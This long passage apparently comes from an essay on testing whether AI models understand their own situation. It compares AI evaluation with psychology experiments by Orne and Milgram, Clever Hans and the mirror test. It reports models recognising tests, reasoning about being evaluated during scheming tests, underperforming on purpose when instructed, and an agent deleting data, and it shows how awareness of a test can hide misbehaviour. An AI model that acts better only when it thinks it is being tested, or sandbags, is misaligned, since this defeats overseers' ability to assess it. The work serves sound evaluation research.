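In the Olmo models, an early stage of assistant training strengthened the internal signal and also made the models mention testing more often (from 0.5% to 3.7% of answers in the smaller model). But the models were hardly more likely to mention testing on the questions with the most test-like probe scores. The correlation between probe scores and mentions of testing stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and in four of the six models the best correlation was lower than one obtained with random weights.

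The low correlations in that comparison show that the probe was a poor guide to which answers would mention testing, but they can't establish that the internal signal and the words are unrelated. All 1,000 questions came from a test, and almost all the answers scored 0, so there was little variation for a probe to predict. If 5% of answers score above 0 and each answer counts separately, even a probe that ranked all of those answers above the rest would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38. For Nemotron, the maximum would be about 0.07.

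An intervention suggests that the direction the probe found can affect what a model says about being tested. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating rose by up to 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and it sometimes returned nothing. But the strongest push was as large as the model's average activation, and a change of that size may have effects that the model's own signal normally doesn't.

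### Information and a view of one's situation

If Bill comes home with mud on his shoes, an observer can work out that he walked through the park. The mud carries this information whether or not Bill remembers the walk, and it doesn't affect what he does next. A successful probe likewise shows that the information is present in the activations, in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that later layers use the information, or use it for more than one purpose. Brain scans of unresponsive patients provide stronger evidence that information is being used, because the patient has to understand an instruction and act on it to produce the pattern.

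A model's activations may also register that a text resembles a test question without representing that the model itself is being tested. Evaluation questions tend to differ in style from ordinary messages, and tracking style helps a model predict text. Nguyen and colleagues found some support for this when their probe misclassified some messages from real users who had asked mathematical questions of the kind that appear in benchmarks.

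A tester could check whether a probe detects the model's situation or just a style of writing by having a real user ask the model to correct the spelling in a list of benchmark questions, so that the text looks like a test but the conversation is real. The tester could also hide a test inside an ordinary request for help with a letter. If the probe's score followed the style of the text in both cases, the probe would be detecting a kind of writing. If the score followed the model's actual circumstances, based on clues about who was asking and why, that would be better evidence that the model represents its own situation. The tester could then check whether the model's answers and actions depend on that representation.

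## When the subject suspects a test

An agent that understands its situation well is more likely to notice a test, and may then behave differently. Carol knew that the siren was only a drill, so her employer learned less from her behaviour than from Bill's about how staff would behave in a fire.

Some tests still work when the subject suspects a test. A patient who knows that the doctor is testing her still has to know what year it is to answer correctly, and a subject who says "this is a test" has correctly described part of her situation. Suspicion causes difficulty when a tester wants to infer what the subject would do outside the test, or to work out from her actions what she thinks is happening. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did.

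### Tearing up the sums

The psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to find out whether hypnotised people are more obedient than others, so he needed a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse or soon give up. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how his team failed to find one. They gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked him to add up every pair of neighbouring numbers. Each sheet took 224 additions, or about 448,000 for the pile. The experimenter took away the volunteer's watch and said that he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up waiting for the volunteer to stop.

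The team then made the task more obviously pointless. After each sheet the volunteer picked up a card with his next instruction, which was always to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. Volunteers still went on for several hours with little sign of annoyance. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, they said it was an endurance test or something of the kind.

Orne calls this work highly informal, and each group had only three or four people. But it shows how easily an observer could misread the volunteers' behaviour. They saw a reason for the futile work, because they knew that they were in an experiment and assumed, correctly, that the experimenter had a purpose. Someone watching through the one-way screen might have thought that they hadn't noticed how futile the work was, or that they would do futile work for anybody. Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the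 Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, suggest asking a secretary to type a letter perfectly, tear it up and type it again. They expect her to quit after two or three rounds.

Orne used "demand characteristics" to mean all the cues from which a subject can work out what an experiment is meant to show. They include campus rumours, how the experimenter recruits people, his manner, the laboratory and the procedure itself. If he gives the same test before and after some treatment, for example, any student will guess that he expects a change. Orne thought most volunteers want to be useful, so they guess the hypothesis and, largely without realising it, help to confirm it. In one of his studies of hypnosis, the expected effect appeared only in people who could say what the experimenter was looking for.

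Guessing the purpose of a test can also push subjects away from the result the tester expects. Orne suspected that this happens when the cues are too obvious, because people become so anxious not to bias the result that they overcorrect. A tester who discovers that a subject had guessed the purpose therefore can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount.

It may be hard even to find out whether a subject suspected a test. A volunteer who has seen through a deception often realises that admitting it would make his results useless, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose them either. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". An experimenter who asks "You didn't realise that the others were actors, did you?" will be told "no", which suits them both. Orne recommends starting with an open question about what the experiment was for, and encouraging people who say they don't know to guess.

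### The man in the next room

Participants' beliefs matter even more in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience at Yale in 1961 and 1962. According to *The Obedience Experiments*, the experimenter told each participant that he would be the teacher in a study of punishment and learning. The learner, who secretly worked for Milgram, sat in the next room with electrodes on his arm. The teacher had to give him an electric shock for each mistake, starting at 15 volts and going up by 15 each time to a maximum of 450. The shocks weren't real, but in one version the learner yelped at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, refused to answer after 300 and was silent from 345. If the teacher objected, the experimenter told him to continue.

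Twenty-five of the 40 participants in this version went on to 450 volts. Milgram concluded that ordinary people will inflict severe pain on a stranger if an authority tells them to. This follows only if the participants believed they were inflicting such pain. A participant who had worked out that the learner was acting understood his situation better than Milgram intended, and his obedience shows only that he was willing to play his part.

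Orne and Holland argue that many participants had probably worked out that nobody was being hurt. The experimenter didn't need a teacher, because he could have pressed the switches himself. He also sat calmly while a man screamed in the next room, all for a rather trivial study of memory. Participants knew that scientists don't usually behave like this, so his calm was evidence that the man was safe. Orne and Holland compare the experiment to a magician's act in which a volunteer releases a guillotine blade above somebody's neck. The volunteer may laugh nervously, but he pulls the lever because he is sure that it will be all right.

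Holland had repeated the experiment in 1967 with three groups. When he questioned people carefully afterwards, three-quarters of those in the ordinary version said they hadn't really believed the deception. He had told a second group beforehand that there would be something "fishy" about the experiment, and a third group that the real shocks were only a tenth as strong as labelled. Neither group obeyed significantly more or less than the first. All three groups seemed anxious, and an experimenter who didn't know which group each person was in couldn't tell them apart.

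Milgram replied to Orne and Holland in print in 1972, and according to Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, he publicly dismissed any suggestion that participants had seen through the deception. His first paper had described a confident businessman who was twitching and stuttering within 20 minutes and begged to stop, but obeyed to the end. Such distress is less persuasive as evidence that participants were deceived after Holland's experiment, in which people who had been told part of the secret also looked distressed. Other behaviour is harder to explain as acting. Russell (2014), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience to Authority “Relationship” Condition*, asks why so many participants secretly stressed the correct answers as they read out the options. They hid this from the experimenter, so they can't have done it to please him.

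Russell discusses a third view, from the psychologist Don Mixon, that participants were distressed because they couldn't be certain whether they were doing harm. They could hear a man in pain, but a responsible expert was telling them to carry on. Before the experiments began, Milgram had changed the label on the last switch from "LETHAL" to "XXX", which made its meaning less clear. Mixon points out that nobody went to the end in the three versions where the harm was least ambiguous. However, in two of these an experimenter told the participant to stop, and in the third the orders came from an apparently ordinary man, so certainty about the harm may not have been why participants stopped.

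### What the participants said they believed

Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared what participants believed with what they did, but Milgram never published the analysis. Gina Perry, a historian of science, found it in Milgram's archive. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't. If belief made no difference, and each version were equally likely to come out either way, at least 18 would show full believers giving lower shocks only about 0.5% of the time.

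Dolan reports that the researchers used 656 questionnaires participants filled in after the experiment. Fifty-six per cent of them had defied the experimenter at some point, and Perry told Dolan that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to do so. The result supports Orne and Holland's claim that the experiment mixed two groups of people who thought they were in quite different situations.

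But the questionnaires can't establish that disbelief made people obey. Participants who went up to 450 volts had a good reason to remember that they never believed the shocks were real, while those who refused had a reason to remember believing it, because that makes their refusal more admirable. Interviews held immediately after the sessions have the same weakness. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an analysis of these interviews by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who found that most participants expressed scepticism. Dolan says that in 91 such recordings, most of those who had obeyed justified it by saying they thought nobody was really being harmed.

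Some of Milgram's participants clearly believed the shocks were real. Smeulers (2020), in *Milgram Revisited*, reports that his team didn't tell the truth straight away to about three-quarters of the 780 participants, and left some of them waiting for months. One had nightmares because he thought he might have killed the man. Another said he had checked the death notices in the newspapers for at least two weeks. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that widespread disbelief can't easily explain how people behaved in these experiments and their many replications, or what they said about the experience.

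Holland found that forewarning people didn't make them significantly more obedient. Despite appearances, this is compatible with Perry's result if Holland's first group was as sceptical as it claimed. If 70% of disbelievers obey and only 30% of believers do, the obedience rate would be 60% in a group where three-quarters disbelieve and 70% in a group where everybody does. A researcher would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

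So the 25 people who went to 450 volts probably included some who thought they were torturing a man, some who were sure they weren't, and some who couldn't decide. We can't tell them apart by which switches they pressed.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

AI researchers have the same difficulty, but they can separate three things that Orne's volunteers tended to do together. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, may consider unprompted that it could be in one, and may behave differently as a result.

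Suppose a tester builds a simulated mailbox for the agent that has to hold orders until the stocktake is over, and carelessly gives every email the same arrival time. If he asks whether the mailbox is real, the agent says that it probably isn't. If he just sets it to work, it may never raise the question, or it may write that the emails look artificial and then handle the orders as it would have anyway. The test is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour at a real company only if the suspicion changes what it does with the orders.

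The models that Li and colleagues tested with *EvalDetectBench* could usually recognise test transcripts when asked. The researchers didn't measure whether models consider, without being asked, that they might be in a test and act on it, because methods for that are less developed, but they do summarise others' findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning such suspicions 20% of the time to 80% during training. OpenAI's o3 started to reason about how its tests worked after training aimed only at making it more capable.

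These figures can't be compared with each other, because the tests differed, or taken as current, because the models all date from 2025. The figures also count only what the models wrote. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mentioned testing less than 1% of the time, but Li and colleagues note that they didn't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. A model that says nothing about a test may still have noticed it, like Orne's volunteers after an experiment.

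It is harder to show that the suspicion affects what a model does. If a model behaves well whenever it mentions a test, the suspicion may have made it careful, or it may already have been careful and so looked harder at its circumstances. An experimenter can try to separate these explanations by changing the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed internal patterns associated with awareness of testing, and safety-related behaviour changed as a result. This is better evidence than a correlation, although altering such a pattern may affect more than the model's view of its situation.

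It is also unclear which way the behaviour will change. A model that suspects a test might behave well to pass, or behave badly because it believes that nothing it does in a simulation can hurt anyone, much as Milgram's sceptical participants seem to have given higher shocks. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do worse than it can, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

This can make a model look safer when only its ability to recognise tests has improved. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it takes for tests and 20% of those it takes for real. If it recognises the test in 80% of test runs, the tester sees it misbehave in 5.6% of them. Its successor has the same tendencies but recognises the test in 95% of runs, so the tester sees misbehaviour in only 2.9%. He would probably report that the rate had almost halved. In real use, if neither model suspected a test, both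 would misbehave 20% of the time.

### Taking the real thing for an exercise

Carol's understanding of drills could lead her to respond too slowly if a real fire broke out at the time on the notice. She would have good evidence that the siren was a drill, so she would walk down the stairs without hurrying. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers in Boston telephoned a military air-defence centre about a hijacked airliner, the person who answered asked whether it was real or an exercise. The centre had an exercise planned for that day. The controllers could tell him at once that it was real, but an agent doesn't always have somebody to ask, and it may feel too sure to ask.

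Orne and Holland describe a study by Orne and Frederick Evans in which five of six hypnotised people threw fuming nitric acid at an assistant when told to, as did all six people who were pretending to be hypnotised. Participants also picked up a snake they knew to be poisonous and took a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers. They said afterwards that they had no doubt the researchers had taken every precaution. They were right, but if the researchers had been careless, the same reasoning would have led them to blind someone. When Orne asked his colleagues to do these things outside any experiment, none of them would do any of them.

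An AI agent could make the same mistake if its developers had trained and tested it mostly in simulations, or if somebody told it that a real system was simulated. Its actions alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. An agent that deletes a real customer's records may have thought they were invented, known they were real, or never considered the question. If it wrote "this is a test environment" before deleting them, that is some evidence that it thought they were invented. But it may have written this because it had weighed the signs, or because the phrase often turns up in such places. If a tester asks it later, it may give a plausible reason that anyone could have given.

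An agent that suspects a test still has to decide what to do in case its suspicion is wrong. Russell quotes one of Milgram's participants who told the experimenter he didn't believe the learner was getting the shocks. When the experimenter asked why, in that case, he wouldn't continue, the man replied that he couldn't take the chance. Another participant, Carl, also thought the experiment was a set-up, and he went on to 450 volts. He told Milgram he would have refused to shoot the learner even if somebody had assured him that the bullets were fake.

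The first man's caution is easy to justify. Suppose that the situation is real with probability *p*, that going ahead would do harm *H* if it is, and that stopping costs *C* in any case. It is better to stop when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If the harm is 100 times as bad as spoiling an experiment, the subject should stop unless he is at least 99% sure that it is a hoax. An agent that reasoned this way would behave much the same in a test as in reality unless it was almost certain which it was in, so a tester could learn a good deal from it even if it was suspicious. Carl's refusal to fire the gun shows that people can apply such a rule to one kind of harm and not to another.

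### What testers can do

One remedy is to make the test more realistic. Milgram moved one version of his experiment from Yale to an office in nearby Bridgeport and hid its connection with the university. Obedience was 47.5% there, compared with 65% in the standard version at Yale. Orne and Holland think the experimenter's calm was less reassuring in an office that didn't belong to a respectable university, while Milgram was interested in the loss of the university's authority. Each version had only 40 people, so the difference could also be due to chance. People in Bridgeport also still knew they were in an experiment.

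A tester can try to find out in advance how much subjects will work out about a test. Orne suggested explaining the whole procedure to people who wouldn't go through it, showing them the materials and asking what they thought the experimenter was trying to prove. *EvalDetectBench* does something similar for AI, since it can show which benchmarks models identify most easily. The results so far are not encouraging, because models tended to recognise every category of benchmark that Li and colleagues tried.

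Another way to make AI tests realistic is to start from a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier replies still come from another model. Li and colleagues had models replace up to nine messages at the end of real conversations. The model that produced the original conversation still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, however many messages were replaced. When the subjects are people, a very realistic test can also distress them, as it did Milgram's participants, who went home thinking that they had killed someone.

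Testers can instead accept that subjects will have suspicions, and vary them on purpose. Orne did this to study sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. He put volunteers in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, so they experienced very little deprivation. Some had to sign a release form and had a red "panic button" in the room. The other ten had no button, and the experimenter told them that they were only there for comparison. On 13 of 14 measures, the first group showed more of the effects that researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation. Both groups were in the same room, so the difference must have come from what they thought was happening to them.

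A tester can run the same task many times with an AI system, saying in some runs that it is a test, in others that it is real, and in the rest nothing. If the model behaves the same way in all three conditions, its suspicions may not matter much. If it behaves differently when told that the task is real, and its behaviour when told nothing resembles its behaviour in a declared test, it had probably assumed that it was being tested. Such statements can have an effect. After Nguyen's model had been told to underperform, a single sentence about real use restored most of its lost accuracy.

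The method depends on the subject believing what the tester says. Orne quotes one subject as saying "Psychologists always lie!", and a model may likewise find it odd to be assured that a task is real. If it disbelieves the assurance, it may take every run for a test and behave the same way in all of them. Holland's three groups may have obeyed equally often for this reason.

The remaining option is to observe ordinary use, where there is no test to detect. Li and colleagues drew some of their real transcripts from a collection of coding sessions in which agents had taken unauthorised actions, gone beyond the task or deleted data, so such records can reveal important behaviour. But the observer can't choose the circumstances or change one detail at a time, and often doesn't know what the right action would have been. Rare behaviour may also take a long time to appear. If a model does something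 dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, the observer has to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By then it has happened to somebody, so this evidence comes too late for a developer deciding whether to release the model.

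## Giving the same test to different kinds of subject

The same question can be an unequal test for a person and a language model, even if both suspect nothing and answer honestly. One of them may have practised, or only one may be able to see a clock. Before saying which understands its situation better, a tester has to show that the question is equally hard for a person and a model that understand their situations equally well.

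### Two wrong dates

A woman has spent three weeks in a ward without windows. When a doctor asks her the date, her answer is nine days off. A tester asks a language model the same question, and its answer is fourteen months off. Neither mistake shows confusion. The woman has had nothing to help her keep count, and the model has no clock to show how long ago its training text ended.

The question fails a condition that psychologists call measurement invariance:

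P(result | ability, kind of subject) = P(result | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Given a subject's ability, the chance of any result should be the same whether the subject is a patient or a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith and regards it as necessary for any valid comparison between groups.

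In this case, let the ability be keeping track of one's circumstances from the evidence one has, and call a subject that lacks it confused. With invented figures, the question might work like this:

| Subject | Wrong date if confused | Wrong date if not confused | Chance of confusion after a wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at home | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Patient in the windowless ward | 90% | 60% | 60% |
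| Model without a clock | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The last column assumes that half the subjects of each kind are confused. For the ward, the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. A wrong date is therefore strong evidence that the person at home is confused, but weak evidence that the patient is. It is no evidence about the model, because the probability that the model is confused is 50% both before and after the wrong answer.

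Sühr and colleagues express a subject's score on a question as

score = α + λ × ability + error

Here α is the average score of a subject without the ability, and λ is how much the ability adds. If a correct date scores 1 and a wrong one 0, α is 0.10 for all three subjects in the table, but λ is 0.85 for the person at home, 0.30 for the patient and 0 for the model. When λ is 0, the question doesn't measure the ability. Researchers can't observe the ability directly, so they give many subjects several questions, estimate α and λ from how the answers vary together, and check whether the estimates differ between groups.

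To know the date, a patient needs a calendar she can see from her bed, and a model needs the date in its prompt or a clock it can consult. An AI agent's developers may already have supplied one of these. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts and calls its tools. The tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its harness, much as a doctor has to decide whether to test a patient's reading with her glasses on.

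With these repairs, both subjects can read out the date. The question is then fair but very easy, and the tester will learn more from a question that makes them use the date, such as whether the appointment in a letter has already passed. He should also reconsider how he marked the original answers. If the patient had said that she had lost count, or the model had said that it had no clock and that a year or more had probably passed since its training, either answer would have described the subject's situation better than a correct guess at the date.

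### Comparing what subjects can do

Developmental psychologists often have to test subjects who can't show what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should learn from these psychologists and compare competence as well as performance. Babies who drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall may just have poor control of their hands, rather than no knowledge of gravity. At a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

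Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract suited to speech.

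He recommends three ways of making a comparison "species-fair": put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while a computer may receive an image that is equally sharp throughout, so a tester could blur the edges of the computer's image. A machine often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call an object whatever she likes, so a tester could make people choose from the same list.

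An unfair comparison can also make people look worse than they are. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied computer-distorted recordings that speech-recognition software could understand. In an earlier study, nobody had been able to write down what the recordings said, and the researchers had called the recordings unintelligible to humans. Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people for each of five experiments with easier ways to answer. People could tell a distorted message from the same recording played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase such as "It is no use crying over spilled…", and solve simple sums. Asking for a full report had hidden what they had taken in, as it had with the people who denied seeing Nartker's red line but could often say which side it was on.

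### Two ways to underrate a machine

Researchers are used to suspecting that a model has given the right answer for the wrong reason. Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that researchers much less often consider whether a competent model has failed for an irrelevant reason. They call overlooking this possibility "auxiliary oversight" and distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause such failures.

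A test may require abilities beyond the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check directly which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank compared the two methods and found that the direct check often gave better results, because answering the question requires a model to judge grammar explicitly as well as follow it.

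A model may also have too little room to compute. When a problem takes several steps, a model can fail it if it has to answer immediately but solve it if it can write out its reasoning first. Similarly, a person may be able to multiply two large numbers on paper but not in her head.

Finally, one process in a model may interfere with another. Researchers trained small models to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face. Some of the models had already developed a general method but kept making mistakes on new sums until they lost the answers they had memorised earlier. Similarly, a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere.

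It is tempting to excuse any failure by blaming an auxiliary demand of the test. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. These conditions are useful, but people can disagree about whether a case meets them. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models were at least as good as the average person at problems such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and asked similar questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did much worse. Webb's team replied that the new problems required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly.

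Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. But finding the letter two places on in a shuffled alphabet requires counting, so it is debatable how separate the counting is from the analogy. A tester could give the models a tool that counts for them. If they still failed, trouble with counting would be a poor explanation for the failure.

The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because it didn't solve the problem as a person would. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, didn't add 36 and 59 the way children learn to at school, but it is still competent at addition if its method works for sums in general. A model that only looked up stored answers would fail on new sums, so it wouldn't be competent at addition even if it explained its answers as a person would.

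Trying an unfamiliar method on new cases is a fairer way to judge it than asking whether it resembles a human one. Mitchell's group gave people and models visual puzzles, represented for the models as grids of numbers, and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the answer. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' other rules fitted all the examples but didn't use the concept the puzzle was supposed to test. Unusual wording alone doesn't show whether such a rule is a shortcut or another good method, but if the rule fails when colours or sizes change in ways that shouldn't matter, it is a shortcut.

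Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for. One might argue that human thought is the only suitable standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. But if doing it the human way were part of the definition of an ability, no experiment could show that a machine had it. Likewise, a person keeps track of the date by counting the days and a model does so by reading a clock before each reply, but both methods can keep the subject's view of its situation up to date.

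### Practice for one side only

A study of grammar shows how much unequal preparation can matter. In English, a verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "The dogs that the boy by the gates feeds are hungry", "are" agrees with "dogs", although "boy" and "gates" are closer. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind, with one clause nested inside another.

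The people had received detailed instructions, training on the task and feedback on their answers, whereas the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed out this difference in 2023 and repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, to serve the same purpose as the instructions and practice given to people. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models, which had earlier done worse than people, then did as well or better, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than anyone had tried on people.

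The examples might have taught the models something instead of merely showing them what to do. But the people's practice could have taught them something too, and a few examples could hardly teach a model English subject-verb agreement from scratch. The original experiment couldn't show that people were better at such sentences, because it compared practised people with unpractised models. This doesn't mean that models process the sentences the way people do.

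Matching the conditions may require giving a person and a model different words. Someone who agrees to take part in an experiment knows she is in one, can see the room and can ask what a question means. A tester who gives a model only the question withholds all of this. But if he adds a long explanation that includes the purpose of the test, the model may know more than the person.

### Horses, dogs and fish

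Animal psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model. In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, tell the time and name the composer of a piece. Some observers suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was away. An official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine.

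According to Mitchell, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 by changing what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the questioner's face was hidden from him. Hans was watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners made these changes without knowing it, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to keep it still.

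Hans could tell when the person in front of him expected him to stop, though he didn't understand arithmetic. A language model may likewise respond to a sign of what the tester wants. Suppose the tester who wrote about the stocktake made the important email slightly longer and clearer than the others because he knew it mattered. The agent might release the orders because of those differences. To control for this, as Pfungst's method suggests, someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test could write all the emails.

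It can take several rounds of experiments to rule out explanations of this kind. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle helped it up, and a square pushed it back down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another team noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. When the team made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the square had pushed it down, the babies preferred the square. The original study's lead author objected in 2015 that the new puppet shows may have made the circle's goal unclear. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and found no significant preference for the helper.

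Psychologists have also underestimated animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test of whether dogs can keep track of an object they can't see. The experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often failed to look behind the screen, so researchers thought dogs couldn't keep track of a hidden object. Later work showed that the container distracts dogs, and they follow it instead of the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

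The mirror test comes closer to testing whether a subject understands its own situation. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it with chimpanzees in 1970. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal touches that part of its own body. To pass, the animal has to recognise that it is the one in the mirror, much as Perry had to realise that he was the shopper with the torn sack. But Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself and still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

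In 2019 Masanori Kohda and his colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, could pass the mirror test. Fish with a brown mark on the throat scraped their throats after looking in a mirror, but not when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. Gallup and other critics objected that the mark looked like a parasite, which cleaner wrasse are always looking for, so seeing it might have triggered the scraping without any self-recognition. Supporters can reply that the resemblance made the test fair, because a fish has no reason to remove a mark that means nothing to it. Both arguments are reasonable, so changing the test to give an animal a motive to respond can also make the response harder to interpret.

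Voudouris and colleagues conclude that testers have to guard against crediting a subject with too little as well as too much. They give an AI example of each. Language models seemed unable to add large numbers, partly because their software splits text into chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so a long number reaches the model as odd chunks instead of separate digits. The models did much better when researchers reduced this problem. By contrast, some image-recognition systems seemed to recognise objects as well as people do, but changes too small for a person to notice could make them fail, because they relied largely on surface features such as texture.

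Whether the subject passes or fails, the tester should remove whatever else could have caused the result and test again. Doing this only after failures, or only after successes, will bias the conclusions. A tester who keeps making the test easier for a model until it passes may end up giving it the answer, as Hans's questioners did.

### How well people really do

Testers can also expect too much of people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias can distort comparisons between AI systems and people, because researchers examine the machine's performance sceptically but give little thought to how they choose and score the human performance they compare it with.

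Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested 117 people on nine AI benchmarks about matters such as humour, morality and other people's beliefs, using a sample of 30 questions from each. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with the official answer only 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark's supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

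A model that scored 80% on such a test would have agreed with the official answers more often than people do, even though it would seem to be 20 points short of human understanding. Many of these questions are matters of opinion. A question about the date or a fire drill has a clearer answer, but people get those wrong too. Some of O'Keeffe's patients without dementia or delirium gave the wrong year, so a tester shouldn't assume that a healthy person would get full marks.

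Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means being right as often as people, from human-like performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about similar things. A test of whether an agent understands its situation doesn't require the agent to be human-like. Mistakes that differ from people's are still useful, because they may show that a question was hard for the agent for a reason that doesn't affect people.

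### The case against using human tests

Sühr and colleagues think that trying to make human tests fair to AI is the wrong approach. They compare giving a model a personality or intelligence test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead.

Their argument has two main parts. First, psychologists choose and score a test's questions by trying them out on a certain population, such as English-speaking adults, and answers may relate differently to ability outside that population. This is why nobody gives young children a university entrance exam. Second, the trait itself may not exist in the new subjects. Psychologists describe personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and models may differ from one another in quite different ways.

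A score similar to a human's doesn't show that a model has the trait being tested. On a common personality questionnaire, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores range from 2.89 to 3.66. Suppose a model answers 4 to everything, including "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2, and the model averages 3 for sociability, which is an ordinary human score even though the two answers contradict each other.

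*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study by Dorner and colleagues in which three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by as much as 1.5 points on the scale. Their answers also didn't group into the five personality traits found in human answers. In another study it reviews, models gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through a questionnaire, apparently because they recognised that they were being evaluated. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) found that models' scores on 43 of 112 subscales differed by 5% to 20.2% between English and seven other languages. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that the tests were useless for models, because either the models of the time lacked human personality or the tests measured something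 else in them.

The scores also fail to predict what models do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some pointed in the opposite direction.

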